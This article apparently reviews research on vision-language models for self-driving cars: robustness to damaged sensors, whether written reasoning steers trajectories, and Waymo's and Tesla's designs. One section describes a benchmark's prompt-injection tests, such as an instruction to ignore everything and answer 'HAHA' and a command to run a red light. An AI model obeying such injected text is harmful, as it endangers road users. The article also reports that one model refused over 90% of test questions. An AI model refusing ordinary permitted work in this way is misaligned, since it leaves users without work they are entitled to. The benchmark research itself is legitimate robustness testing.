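Models also seem to have difficulty judging existing motion. In *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026), they scored between 7% and 25% on detecting acceleration and between 8% and 33% on estimating direction. GPT-4o mini scored 55% overall, compared with 42% for the larger GPT-4o. People scored only modestly higher than the best models, so some of the questions may be hard to answer from the material provided.

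### Good pixels, bad descriptions

A conventional vision test may not reveal these failures. Cheng and Li (2026), in *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, compared language errors with the accuracy of semantic segmentation, in which a network gives every pixel a class such as road or person. The usual score, mIoU, is the mean intersection over union across the classes. For language, Cheng and Li defined three measures:

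- The hallucination rate is the share of the objects a model names that are not in the scene.
- The critical omission rate is the share of scenes in which the model leaves out at least one kind of safety-critical object that is present.
- The safety misinterpretation rate is the share of scenes in which the model wrongly judges whether it is safe to proceed.

Suppose a street contains a car, a pedestrian and a distant cyclist, and the model lists a car, a pedestrian and a bus. One of the three listed objects, the bus, is not there, so the model's hallucination rate for this scene is one-third. The model also missed the cyclist, so the scene counts as a critical omission. A segmentation network that missed the same cyclist might lose very little mIoU, because the cyclist covers few pixels.

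Cheng and Li damaged street images with blur, darkness and black rectangles. Lower mIoU correlated moderately with more omissions, but only weakly with hallucinations and hardly at all with safety judgements. With medium blur, the mIoU of one segmentation network fell from 0.77 to 0.59. On the same images, the safety misinterpretation rate of CLIP, a model that matches images to text labels, fell from 0.58 to 0.24. Blur should not make safety easier to judge, so CLIP had probably shifted towards one answer that happened to fit the labels.

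The measures explain part of this disconnect. CLIP's omission rate was already 0.94 on undamaged images, so it had little room to rise. Cheng and Li kept only CLIP's top few labels for each image, so a busy street could count as an omission even if CLIP matched it well. Qwen2-VL's safety misinterpretation rate was at least 0.98 throughout, but at most 22% of its replies contained a clear yes or no, and the rest counted as errors. The VLMs also received only the images, not the segmentation, so the study cannot show errors passing from one system to the other.

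### The RoboSense Challenge

DriveBench has since become the basis of a competition. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The RoboSense Challenge*, report the results of the 2025 event, which included a track on answering driving questions from damaged images. The final score gives 80% of the weight to a second phase, in which naming the damage was one of the tasks. The table shows second-phase results and the final score for the two best teams and for the unmodified baseline model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B:

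| Score (%) | Perception, multiple choice | Planning, whole scene | Naming the damage | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TQL | 53.1 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 61.0 |
| UCAS-CSU | 84.7 | 64.2 | 99.0 | 58.6 |
| Baseline | 78.6 | 30.8 | 81.7 | 43.5 |

TQL fine-tuned InternVL3 8B, gave more weight to under-represented tasks, and combined the answers of several models by voting. UCAS-CSU used the much larger Qwen2.5-VL 72B and changed its input, writing a separate prompt for each type of question and adding close-ups of the object marked in the image and, where they helped, earlier frames.

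TQL identified every kind of damage correctly, but its accuracy on the multiple-choice perception questions was 25 points below the baseline's. In the first phase it had scored 92.5% on such questions. A model can evidently learn to recognise damage but may still be unreliable about what the cars around it are doing.

A language model assigned the planning scores, as in DriveBench, and the published results include no test without images. The planning gains of 19 to 33 points over the baseline could therefore come from better use of the cameras, from answers that suit the judge, or from both. Running the winning systems on black images would separate the two effects with very little effort.

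### Have newer models been tested?

The models in these studies are well behind the best ones available in December 2026. The newer open models are from the Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 families, both released in 2025. GPT-4o, from 2024, is still the usual commercial comparison, though Gangisetty and colleagues tested no commercial model. *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* excluded Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro because the model refused to answer more than 90% of the questions.

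The latest large models may well do better on all of these tests, but they are less likely to run inside a car, where answers must come quickly. Models of 2 to 8 billion parameters are closer to the size a car can run, and the 2026 evidence of ungrounded answers is strongest for them.

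## Whether language steers the car: RoboDriveVLM and Alpamayo

The models in DriveBench only had to answer questions. To drive, a model has to output a trajectory, and many models write a few sentences of reasoning first. A good trajectory doesn't prove that the model used those sentences, or even the camera images, because continuing at the same speed in the same direction is the right choice most of the time.

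### Lidar as a picture

Few language models for driving take lidar data. *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) converts it into a top-down image, leaving out points on the ground and using the colour channels to record height. The software draws a second image from the radar points, with lines showing how fast objects are moving. A vision-language model, LLaVA-Interleave, receives these two images, along with the camera images and a text prompt, and writes the car's future positions as tokens. The design needs fine-tuning on nuScenes but no separate lidar encoder.

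To test it, Liao and colleagues built RoboDriveBench, which has 5,689 frames for each of eleven kinds of damage. Six affect the sensors: darkness, brightness, fog, snow, rain and motion blur, each at three strengths. The damage applies to both camera and lidar, except that darkness leaves the lidar untouched. The other five affect the prompt:

- Bit errors insert, delete or reorder single characters.
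- Transmission errors delete whole words.
- A driver's command, such as "Run the red light", appears at the end of the prompt.
- Passengers' conversation appears there instead, such as someone wondering whether a sign said 60 or 80.
- A malicious instruction tells the model to ignore everything else and answer "HAHA".

The benchmark scores plans by their distance from the human driver's path, averaged over three seconds, and by collision rate. Sometimes a language model writes no usable trajectory at all, and ordinary scoring leaves those frames out. Liao and colleagues therefore added a penalty:

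MCL2 = (error with damage / error without damage) × (1 + unusable answers / all answers)

A second measure, MCC, does the same with the collision rate. A result of 100% means that the damage made no difference.

The penalty is too mild. After the malicious instruction, RoboDriveVLM gave no usable trajectory for 2,916 of the 5,689 frames. Its collision rate on the remaining frames happened to fall from 0.14% to 0.10%, which cancelled the penalty. The resulting MCC was 101%, about the same safety score as without the instruction.

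### Damaged sensors

Liao and colleagues compared RoboDriveVLM with two camera-based networks that have no language model, UniAD and VAD, and with two language-driven systems, DriveVLM and OpenEMMA. They rebuilt the last two on LLaVA-Interleave. The table gives averages over the six kinds of sensor damage:

| Model | Error, clean (m) | Error, damaged (m) | Collisions, clean (%) | Collisions, damaged (%) |
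|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD (no language) | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| VAD (no language) | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| DriveVLM | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| OpenEMMA | 0.95 | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| RoboDriveVLM | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

Liao and colleagues conclude that language-driven models hold up better when sensors are damaged. The collision rates support this, since UniAD's rose fivefold and OpenEMMA's did not rise. But relative increases make a model look better if its collision rate was already high. With damaged sensors, UniAD's collision rate was 0.65%, not far from OpenEMMA's 0.56%. The distance errors give the conclusion little support. VAD's grew by 19%, about the same as DriveVLM's 18%, and the camera-only RoboDriveVLM's grew by 31%.

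A plan's distance from the recorded path of a human driver is also a poor guide to its safety. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), from a research group that runs a driving challenge with NVIDIA, points out that a change of speed within the lane can score worse than swerving off the road. If the human drove at 50 km/h, a plan that stays in the lane at 40 km/h is 2.8, 5.6 and 8.3 metres behind after one, two and three seconds, an average error of 5.6 metres. A plan that matches the human's speed but drifts sideways by 1, 2 and 3 metres at those times has an average error of 2 metres.

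Lidar helped RoboDriveVLM in most conditions. In the thickest fog, the full model's error was 0.44 metres, compared with 0.75 for the camera-only version. In moderate darkness the errors were 0.40 and 0.56 metres, but at the darkest setting the full model did slightly worse, at 0.91 metres against 0.89. The lidar data was undamaged throughout, but the model did not rely on it when the camera images became almost useless.

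### Damaged prompts

The next table gives the average error in metres when only the prompt is damaged, with the number of unusable answers in brackets:

| Prompt | DriveVLM | OpenEMMA | RoboDriveVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.69 (3) | 0.95 (51) | 0.39 (0) |
| Bit errors | 1.83 (19) | 1.08 (58) | 0.42 (0) |
| Missing words | 0.80 (7) | 1.06 (51) | 1.35 (0) |
| Driver's command | 0.69 (5) | 1.08 (37) | 0.43 (0) |
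| Conversation | 0.71 (101) | 1.06 (2,919) | 0.44 (0) |
| Malicious instruction | 0.92 (673) | 1.10 (2,490) | 0.40 (2,916) |

Each system has at least one serious weakness. Missing words more than tripled RoboDriveVLM's error and raised the error of its camera-only version from 0.43 to 1.92 metres. The darkest images raised the camera-only version's error only to 0.89 metres. Ordinary conversation made OpenEMMA's answers unusable in half the frames. A driver's command barely changed the distance errors, but it raised RoboDriveVLM's collision rate from 0.14% to 0.23%.

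Liao and colleagues blame some of these failures on reasoning in several turns. In the first turn, the rebuilt DriveVLM describes the scene and lists the important objects. In the second, it analyses the scene using that description and the car's recent path. In the third, it plans, with all the earlier text in its input. If the first turn leaves out a pedestrian, the second may analyse an empty road and the third may plan to drive on. If each turn had a 10% chance of adding an error and later turns never corrected one, about 27% of plans (1 − 0.9³) would be affected by an error. The later turns also receive the images, so they may correct some errors.

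The bit-error results fit this account. Bit errors raised DriveVLM's error from 0.69 to 1.83 metres but hardly affected RoboDriveVLM, which plans in one turn. Other results don't fit. OpenEMMA also reasons in stages, but bit errors harmed it no more than anything else did. Missing words hurt RoboDriveVLM far more. DriveVLM also produced the fewest unusable answers after the malicious instruction, which Liao and colleagues credit to its extra turns. The rebuilt systems differ in their inputs as well as their reasoning, and the team had no labels for training the descriptions and analyses. Running one model with and without the intermediate turns would test the account better.

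The team also proposed a remedy called test-time adaptation. RoboDriveVLM plans from the camera alone, from the lidar alone and from all its inputs together. The software then trains the model towards the answer with the highest probability, using 32 examples from the test data. This cut the unusable answers under malicious instructions from 2,916 to 32 and halved the error when words were missing. But the model had already trained on examples from the test, and a car facing an attack for the first time would have no examples of it to train on. The method also assumes that the most confident answer is the most accurate, but a model that ignores its sensors can be very confident.

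### Ignoring the image looks like robustness

A model that ignores the camera is unaffected by fog on the camera, so it can get a better robustness score than a model that uses it. Suppose one model has an error of 1 metre with clean images, foggy images and images from a different street. Another has an error of 0.4 metres with clean images, 0.6 in fog and 2.5 with images from the wrong street. RoboDriveBench would give the first a perfect MCL2 of 100% and the second 150%, although only the second uses the camera images.

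OpenEMMA's results resemble the first model's. Its error was between 1.07 and 1.11 metres under every kind and strength of sensor damage, and the error fell slightly as the fog thickened. When Liao and colleagues damaged only the prompt, the error was between 1.06 and 1.10. It was 0.95 with everything clean, but clean images with a slightly altered prompt gave about 1.08, so the images probably don't explain the difference. OpenEMMA also receives the car's speed and curvature over the last five seconds as text, and a plan that mostly continued those numbers would produce this pattern.

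This interpretation doesn't fit every model in the comparison. The camera-only RoboDriveVLM's error rose from 0.51 to 0.56 to 0.89 metres as the images got darker, so its plans do depend on them.

Swapping the images would separate the two explanations. The tester would keep the prompt and the car's recent motion from one scene but use images from a scene that calls for a different action, such as a queue at a red light instead of an open road. A model that uses its cameras should now plan badly. If its error barely changes, it is barely using the images, and its robustness to fog doesn't show that it sees well in fog. Blank images, which DriveBench used in its question-answering tests, are easier to make but harder to interpret, because a black frame is unlike anything in the training data and could confuse the model. Liao and colleagues report neither control.

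### Plans that survive the wrong images and the wrong reasoning

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, had already run the swap on other models. They built DriveMind, a dataset of about 50,000 examples, from nuPlan, a large collection of real drives with its own 0-to-100 score for planning. Each example keeps the camera images separate from the text that gives the car's speed, recent positions and destination. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning for each example after seeing the labelled scene and the path the human driver took.

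Song and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL 7B several times, leaving out different inputs. In the last two rows, they trained the model on everything and changed one thing during the test. The scores are for plans three seconds long:

| Version | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, motion and route text, written reasoning | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Without reasoning | 92.6 | 92.6 |
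| Without reasoning or images | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Without motion and route text | 54.6 | 79.2 |
| Images swapped for a contradictory scene | 92.4 | 92.3 |
| Decision in the reasoning swapped for an incompatible one | 92.4 | 92.2 |

The model drove equally well without images. With a second model, LLaVA-1.6, the version without images scored slightly higher than the full version. Song and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is a by-product of training and does not cause the plan. They call this the reasoning-planning disconnect.

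They also altered the motion text, in one test by adding a false sideways speed equal to a tenth of the car's forward speed. At 10 m/s, that is 1 m/s, which would move the car 3 metres sideways in three seconds if the model followed it exactly. On average, the end of the model's planned path moved 2.17 times as far as the false speed implied, compared with 1.35 times for GPT-4o, which had no driving training. In another test, they mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent path. In every case they inspected, the model wrote correct reasoning for a turn in one direction, such as left, and then planned a turn in the other.

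Some of the disconnect comes from the benchmark. Over three seconds, a car's speed and heading predict most of its path, and a model that can score 92 from them has little to gain from learning to use images. The blind version's collision rate was 2.45%, against 2.15% for the full version, so too few of the test's cases depend on images. When the motion text was also left out of training, the model reached 79.2 in closed loop, far above its 37.0 before fine-tuning, so it can learn something from images if it has nothing easier to use.

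The swapped-reasoning test was also narrow, because Song and colleagues replaced only the final decision. They left the description and analysis of the scene in place, so the plan could still have used those parts. Removing the reasoning from training altogether was a stronger test, and it made no difference either. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by rewarding good outputs, didn't help. The team rewarded correct positions, correct speeds and the right format, but not agreement between the reasoning and the plan.

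### Alpamayo-R1: reasoning traces and a trajectory decoder

The training of NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, since renamed Alpamayo 1, does reward that agreement. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the model takes camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a short reasoning trace, and then produces a path for about the next six seconds. It doesn't use lidar.

NVIDIA calls its trace format Chain of Causation. Each trace gives a driving decision from a fixed list, such as yielding or changing lane, and only the causes that led to it, which must be visible in the two seconds before the decision. Human annotators mark the causes before they watch the next six seconds and label the decision, so that braking isn't attributed to an event that hadn't happened yet. People labelled some of the 700,000 video segments, and models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest.

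The decoder works with 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, one for each tenth of a second, and ordinary equations of motion turn them into positions. It uses a method called flow matching. In training, the software mixes a real sequence a with random noise ε,

a_t = t · a + (1 − t) · ε,

and a network learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the real sequence. On the road, the decoder starts from pure noise and takes small steps in the predicted direction. Suppose the noise gives an acceleration of 2.0 m/s² and the right value is −1.0. The direction is −3.0, and five steps of one-fifth each lead through 1.4, 0.8, 0.2 and −0.4 to −1.0.

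At every step, the decoder can use the language model's internal state for the images, the past motion and the written trace. Oksuz and colleagues give the general formula for such designs, in which the trajectory is a function of the sensor data, the prompt and the written text. The trace can therefore affect the trajectory, but the design doesn't guarantee that it will.

Generating the trajectory with flow matching takes about 9 milliseconds, compared with 222 for writing it token by token. Generating the 40 tokens of reasoning takes 70 milliseconds. The whole model takes 99 milliseconds on an Nvidia RTX 6000 Pro graphics card, and a version without reasoning takes 29. At 50 km/h, the car travels 1.4 metres in 99 milliseconds and 0.4 metres in 29.

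### Measuring whether words and motion agree

To measure consistency, NVIDIA's software converts the planned path into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left". It also extracts the intended behaviour from the trace. The score is 1 if the two match in both speed and steering, and 0 if they don't or if the software can't interpret the trace.

The next table shows how reinforcement learning changed a small, half-billion-parameter version of the model. A large reasoning model graded the traces from 0 to 5 by comparing them with the reference traces. The path error is the average distance from the human driver's path.

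| Training | Path error (m) | Reasoning grade | Consistency | Close encounters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9 |
| + reward for reasoning | 2.19 | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8 |
| + reward for consistency | 1.92 | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2 |
| + reward for safety | 1.94 | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7 |

After imitation training, the text and the motion agreed in 62% of cases. Rewarding only the reasoning produced much better explanations, but they matched the car's path less often. So a model can learn to explain driving without learning to drive accordingly, as Song and colleagues also found. With the consistency reward, the two agreed 85% of the time and the path error fell too. However, NVIDIA released the 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1 without this reinforcement learning, so the 85% figure does not apply to the model that other groups can download.

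Consistency between the text and the plan doesn't show that the text steers the car. At a red light, the model might write "stop" and plan a stop because it detected the light, with neither output depending on the other. The reward can also teach the model to describe whatever it was going to plan anyway. Either case would raise the score as much as a plan that followed the text.

Editing a model's written reasoning would directly test whether it steers the car. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) calls a driving model faithful if changing a step in its reasoning changes its action to match. If someone replaces "keep lane" with "turn right", the path should turn right, even though the images still call for staying in the lane. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) applies the same test to language models in general and treats a reasoning trace as weak evidence when editing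 it hardly affects the answer. The Alpamayo-R1 paper includes no test of this kind.

A perfectly faithful model would not necessarily be safer. If the path depended only on the text, a trace that left out a pedestrian would produce a path that didn't account for the pedestrian, which is the accumulation of errors that Liao and colleagues describe. A decoder that also used the images could still avoid the pedestrian, but then the trace would not correctly explain why the car moved that way. Engineers who want to use traces to investigate crashes may therefore prefer a different design from engineers who want the best driving.

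### What reasoning added to Alpamayo's driving

The NVIDIA team compared models trained on the same data with and without reasoning. In difficult scenes, they measured the distance between the human's path and the closest of six planned paths over six seconds. The distance was 0.99 metres for the model that output only trajectories, 0.93 for one that also output short action labels, and 0.87 for one that wrote full reasoning traces. About half of the gain came from the labels alone.

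Knowing the route reduced the error more than reasoning did. On the ordinary test set, the small model had an error of 0.97 metres with neither. Adding reasoning alone reduced it to 0.96, adding the route alone reduced it to 0.83, and adding both reduced it to 0.79.

NVIDIA also drove the model in AlpaSim, its closed-loop simulator. AlpaSim reconstructs recorded drives in 3D, so it can render what the cameras would see if the car left its original path. In 75 difficult 20-second scenarios, the model left the road 11% of the time with reasoning and 17% without. With reasoning, the average distance between incidents rose from 0.38 to 0.50 kilometres. When NVIDIA counted only close encounters that were the car's own fault, the distance was 0.87 kilometres with reasoning and 0.86 without.

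These results are good evidence that training on reasoning helps, at least in keeping the car on the road, but weaker evidence that the text matters while the car is driving. Learning to write reasoning traces may have taught the network to notice barriers and traffic lights, which could still help if the model generated no text on the road. Testing the trained model with its text turned off, or replaced with the trace from another scene, would separate the two effects.

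### A small policy without language

According to KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (November 2026), a camera-only policy with 68 million parameters scored higher in AlpaSim than both Alpamayo 1 and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5. The policy, part of an open package called py123d_garage, has no language model and produces no written reasoning. Alpamayo 1 has roughly 150 times as many parameters. The policy trained on about 1,800 hours of public data, compared with 80,000 hours for Alpamayo 1, and training took less than a day on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips.

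The network takes as input the front camera's current image and the one from a second earlier, the car's speed and, optionally, points on the route 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead. It could use lidar, but KE:SAI left lidar out because some of the six benchmarks in its tests don't provide it.

The training targets the same shortcut that Song and colleagues exposed. A policy that knows its speed can learn to maintain it, and then brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. A policy that knows its route can learn to steer for the next point even when that point is off the road. KE:SAI therefore introduces these inputs late:

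1. The network learns to recognise the road and other road users from images.
2. It learns to plan, with the car's speed but no route points.
3. It receives route points while the image-processing part stays fixed. The software hides each point 91% of the time, so all three are missing in 0.91³, or 75%, of the examples.

The result shows that a policy doesn't need language to match Alpamayo 1 in this simulator, but it doesn't show that language is useless, because the two models differ in size, data, inputs and training method. About seven hours of KE:SAI's training data also came from AlpaSim's own training scenes, so the policy had trained on images like those in the test. Isolating the effect of language would require adding reasoning traces to KE:SAI's policy, or training Alpamayo with KE:SAI's three stages and no text. *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) reports another strong camera-only planner,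 which learns from a teacher trained in simulation rather than from human drivers. It leads on several benchmarks, but one of the image encoders it builds on, SigLIP2, learned from pairs of images and text, so language can help train a car's vision even if the car never generates text.

KE:SAI's comparison also leaves out NVIDIA's newer models. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* describes Alpamayo 2 Super, which has 32 billion parameters, uses cameras all round the car and does include reinforcement learning. Developers can use it to train smaller models that run in the car. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduces one of these, Alpamayo 2 Edge, which has 2 billion parameters and writes reasoning only when the scene requires it. On NVIDIA's in-car computer, it takes 160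 to 190 milliseconds to turn images into a path, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.2 to 2.6 metres.

NVIDIA reports that reinforcement learning in the simulator improved this model's driving by 48.9%. That gain comes from closed-loop practice and is little evidence about the role of language. NVIDIA also uses a separate model, AlpaJudge, to grade the reasoning and provide rewards. High grades from AlpaJudge would not show that the text guides the car, because in the Alpamayo-R1 experiments, a reward for good reasoning made text and motion agree less often until the team added the consistency reward.

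The main argument for language is that general knowledge should help a car handle things it has never met, but most of these benchmarks hardly test that. In a September 2026 lecture summarised in KE:SAI's *Talks*, Andreas Geiger presented Fail2Drive, a set of 100 paired routes in the CARLA simulator that includes 30 objects absent from the training data. Leading policies did much worse on the unfamiliar versions, both with a language model, as in SimLingo, and without one, as in TransFuser++. Some ignored the new obstacles.

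## Waymo's two channels, and the case for cameras alone

Waymo uses a language model for scenes its robotaxis have rarely encountered, but doesn't let the model drive alone. Its December 2025 blog post, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, describes two channels that process the scene side by side and a decoder that plans the car's path from both. Its rival Tesla has dropped radar and ultrasonic sensors, never adopted lidar, and argues that extra sensors make a car less safe.

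Most public information about Waymo's design comes from Waymo. Outsiders can study what the cars do on the road, but they can't test the language model or the decoder separately.

### From sensors to a trajectory

Waymo calls the system the Waymo Foundation Model. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, gave a diagram of what passes between its three parts, and the blog post supplies most of the detail:

| Part | Input | Output |
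|---|---|---|
| Sensor fusion encoder | Camera, lidar and radar data over time | Objects, their attributes, embeddings |
| Driving VLM | Camera images, text prompts | Embeddings, descriptions, reasons |
| World decoder | Output of the encoder and the VLM | Trajectories, predicted movements of other road users, maps, signals for checking trajectories |

Engineers can't directly read embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning comes from training, but they can read the list of objects and check it for missing pedestrians. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, which draws on an interview with Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov, gives this kind of testing as a main reason for keeping separate parts.

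Engineers can still train the separate parts together. When the decoder predicts the wrong action for a recorded scene, the error signal can pass back through the encoder and the VLM and adjust them too. Tesla and the British company Wayve also use this method, called end-to-end training.

The full models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo uses them as teachers to train smaller student models, a process called distillation. A recorded drive shows one outcome per scene, such as the driver keeping going, while a teacher can give probabilities for several, such as 80% for keeping going, 15% for slowing and 5% for changing lane. In the usual form of distillation, the student learns to reproduce those probabilities. Waymo hasn't published its method or the size of its students, but it says the onboard models have the same structure as the large ones, which implies that a small VLM runs in the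 car. It is uncertain how much of the large model's general knowledge the student keeps, because it learns mainly from the scenes in its training set, and few of those contain anything as rare as a burning car.

### The burning vehicle

Waymo trained the VLM using Gemini, Google's family of large multimodal models, and then trained it further on Waymo's own driving data. Waymo illustrates the VLM's purpose with the example of a vehicle on fire ahead, with open lanes past it.

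When a stationary vehicle is on fire, the sensor fusion encoder measures its position and size and finds free space beside it. Based on geometry alone, the self-driving car should drive past, as it would pass any broken-down vehicle. But the VLM can recognise the flames in the camera images, and its broad training links a burning vehicle with danger to anyone nearby. It sends a signal about the meaning of the scene to the decoder, which can then choose a different route or turn the car around.

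Both channels are correct here, because the lane is clear but the car still shouldn't use it. The mismatch is in what the scene means, which lidar can't measure. Comparing camera and lidar detections would reveal no conflict, because both sensors place the same vehicle in the same spot.

Waymo offers the case as an illustration. It doesn't report how often the VLM changes a route, or how often it is wrong when it does. False alarms also matter, because if the VLM mistook steam from a manhole for smoke, the same signal could turn the car around unnecessarily.

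### Where the channels can conflict

The blog post names only camera data as the VLM's sensor input. In darkness, dust or glare, the encoder can still use lidar and radar, but the VLM has a nearly useless image. It may describe the road confidently anyway, as several models did in DriveBench. The two channels' errors also aren't independent, because both use the cameras. A wet leaf over the front lens would degrade both.

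The VLM is also slower, though Waymo hasn't published its delay. Dolgov gives an object appearing from behind a parked car as an example of where speed matters.

The decoder needs the age of each description as well as its content, because the scene can change before the description arrives. A police officer's hand signal can change from "stop" to "go" in one second, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, gives hand signals at a crash site as a typical task for a VLM. The same delay would be harmless for a description of a burning vehicle.

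When the channels disagree, the decoder resolves the conflict, and Waymo has published no rule for which channel takes priority. The weight the decoder gives each channel depends on its training. Suppose that in 1,000 recorded scenes the VLM warns of a danger that the geometry doesn't show, and 950 of the warnings are false. Suppose also that nothing else in the data separates the true warnings from the false ones. A decoder trained only to predict what human drivers did would learn to ignore the warnings, because ignoring them gives 50 wrong predictions and following them gives 950.

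The answer changes when some mistakes are worse than others. If a needless detour carries a penalty of 1 and driving into danger a penalty of 100, ignoring the signal gives a total penalty of 5,000 and obeying it gives 950. Reinforcement learning can account for such penalties, and Waymo trains its driver in simulation with rewards and penalties. It hasn't published the values, so outsiders can't tell how the decoder treats a warning that is usually false. Waymo could measure how much the VLM influences the driving with a version of the DriveMind swap test, by giving the decoder the VLM's output from a different scene.

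*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* recommended two channels, each able to drive the car safely on its own. Waymo's two channels can't replace each other, because the encoder supplies measurements and the VLM supplies general knowledge. A fault in the decoder also affects the output of both.

### What the validation layer checks

According to Waymo's 2026 post, a separate onboard AI system checks every trajectory the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws before the car follows it. If a trajectory would break a limit or risk a collision, the system acts as a "hard backstop". Waymo doesn't describe what the car does after the system rejects a trajectory.

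Such a test could, for example, check braking distance. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 14 metres to stop. Suppose a pedestrian is 30 metres ahead and the proposed plan keeps the same speed for 1.5 seconds. The car would travel 21 metres and have only 9 left to stop, so the layer should reject the plan. If a lidar fault places the pedestrian at 45 metres, the car appears to have 24 metres left, and the same plan passes. If the encoder misses the pedestrian, the layer has no pedestrian to test the plan against.

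The validation layer that Waymo calls independent is separate from the model that proposes the trajectory, but the company's description suggests that it still depends on perception. According to the December 2025 post, the foundation model's lists of objects and road elements make safety checks in the car possible, and the decoder supplies signals for validating trajectories. If the layer gets its pedestrians from the encoder's list, it can reject a bad trajectory, but it can't detect errors in the list, such as a missing pedestrian.

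An additional check on raw lidar points would reduce this dependence, because it could stop the car for something solid in its path even if the encoder had missed it. Waymo doesn't say whether its layer includes such a check.

Driving past the burning vehicle may be legal and physically possible, so a check of physics and traffic law alone would approve the plan. Waymo says the layer also uses reasoning "inspired by Generative AI", which might cover such cases, but gives no examples. Without that reasoning, the car's response to the fire would depend entirely on how the decoder weighed the VLM's signal.

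Waymo's development tools raise a similar question. An AI called the Critic reviews recorded and simulated drives, and Thirumalai writes that without a good critic the driver risks "grading its own homework". But Waymo builds the driver, the simulator and the Critic from the same foundation model. If that model represents some kind of obstacle poorly, the driver may mishandle it, the simulator may rarely produce a realistic version of it, and the Critic may overlook the mistake.

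### EMMA, the camera-only predecessor

Waymo's earlier research model, EMMA, announced in October 2024, did not use lidar. It was built on Gemini and took camera images, with all other inputs given as text. It produced a trajectory, a list of detected objects and a description of the road layout, also as text.

EMMA did better when Waymo trained one model on several driving tasks than when it trained a separate model for each. Writing out its reasoning improved its planning by 6.7%. In one demonstration, it gave way to a dog on the road, although Waymo hadn't trained it to detect dogs.

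Waymo also listed what EMMA lacked:

- It didn't use lidar or radar.
- It couldn't process long stretches of video, so it had little memory of what had just happened.
- It took too long to produce an answer.
- Waymo needed more efficient ways to test it in simulation.
- Engineers needed a way to verify the intermediate steps behind its decisions.

The later design addresses each of these points. The sensor fusion encoder adds lidar and radar and combines readings over time, the student models run faster than the teacher models, and the lists of objects give engineers intermediate results to inspect. Dolgov told Understanding AI that a single model like EMMA makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale.

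Understanding AI argues that the rivals' systems are more alike than their marketing suggests. Without the sensor fusion encoder, Waymo's system would look much like Tesla's or Wayve's. Wayve's diagram also includes a "safety expert sub-system", but the company hasn't explained how it works. The companies differ more clearly in their choice of sensors.

### The case for cameras alone

The best-known argument for using cameras alone is that people drive with their eyes. According to Crypto News Navigator, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, made it at a conference in January 2026 and described driving as an AI problem, not a sensor problem. By this reasoning, if a human brain can get enough information from two eyes, a good enough network should manage with several cameras that have an uninterrupted view.

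Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, goes further and argues that extra sensors do harm. "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" he asked in an August 2025 post quoted by Electrek (2025). Musk calls the problem "sensor contention" and says Tesla turned off the radars in its cars to make them safer.

The misalignment tests support part of this, since some fused networks did worse with a misaligned camera than with lidar alone. A car with only cameras avoids that problem, although its cameras still need calibration relative to one another.

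In tests with one sensor missing, networks that combine cameras and lidar usually lost more accuracy without lidar than without cameras, which counts against Tesla's choice to use cameras alone. Those networks were trained with both sensors, so the results don't show how well a system designed for cameras alone could do. A car with only lidar also couldn't read a traffic light. But the tests give no reason to expect cameras to be the better sensor to keep for locating objects.

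Disagreement between sensors warns the software that one of them may be wrong. Removing a sensor takes away that warning without correcting the error. A camera-only system can compare successive frames or images from overlapping cameras, but fog or low sun can degrade all of those images at once.

Cost is a stronger argument for using cameras alone. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* puts the US market at more than 3.6 billion ride-hailing trips a year, and serving it with robotaxis would take millions of vehicles. Waymo's current cars carry 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars, according to Crypto News Navigator, while a Tesla has fewer than ten cameras. A cheaper car could reach more cities sooner. If it were safer than human drivers but less safe than Waymo's cars, it might still prevent more crashes in total than Waymo's by replacing more human driving.

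The price gap is shrinking, though. Waymo's next version has 13 cameras and four lidars. Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) says Waymo's whole package, including the car, reportedly costs close to $60,000, and estimates that a camera-only car is about $20,000 cheaper.

Cheap sensors also make it easier to collect driving data on a large scale. Tesla has said that its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or about 206 million miles a day. That is roughly the total distance Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by August 2026. The two figures aren't equivalent, because Tesla's includes all driving, whether by a person or by software. Still, a fleet that size will pass far more burning vehicles than Waymo's will, and its recordings could be used to train a network on how drivers respond to them.

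More training data helps least when the camera records nothing useful. A network trained on a million foggy drives can learn to slow down in fog, which is often the right response, but it can't detect a pedestrian who left no trace in the image.

### Waymo's reply

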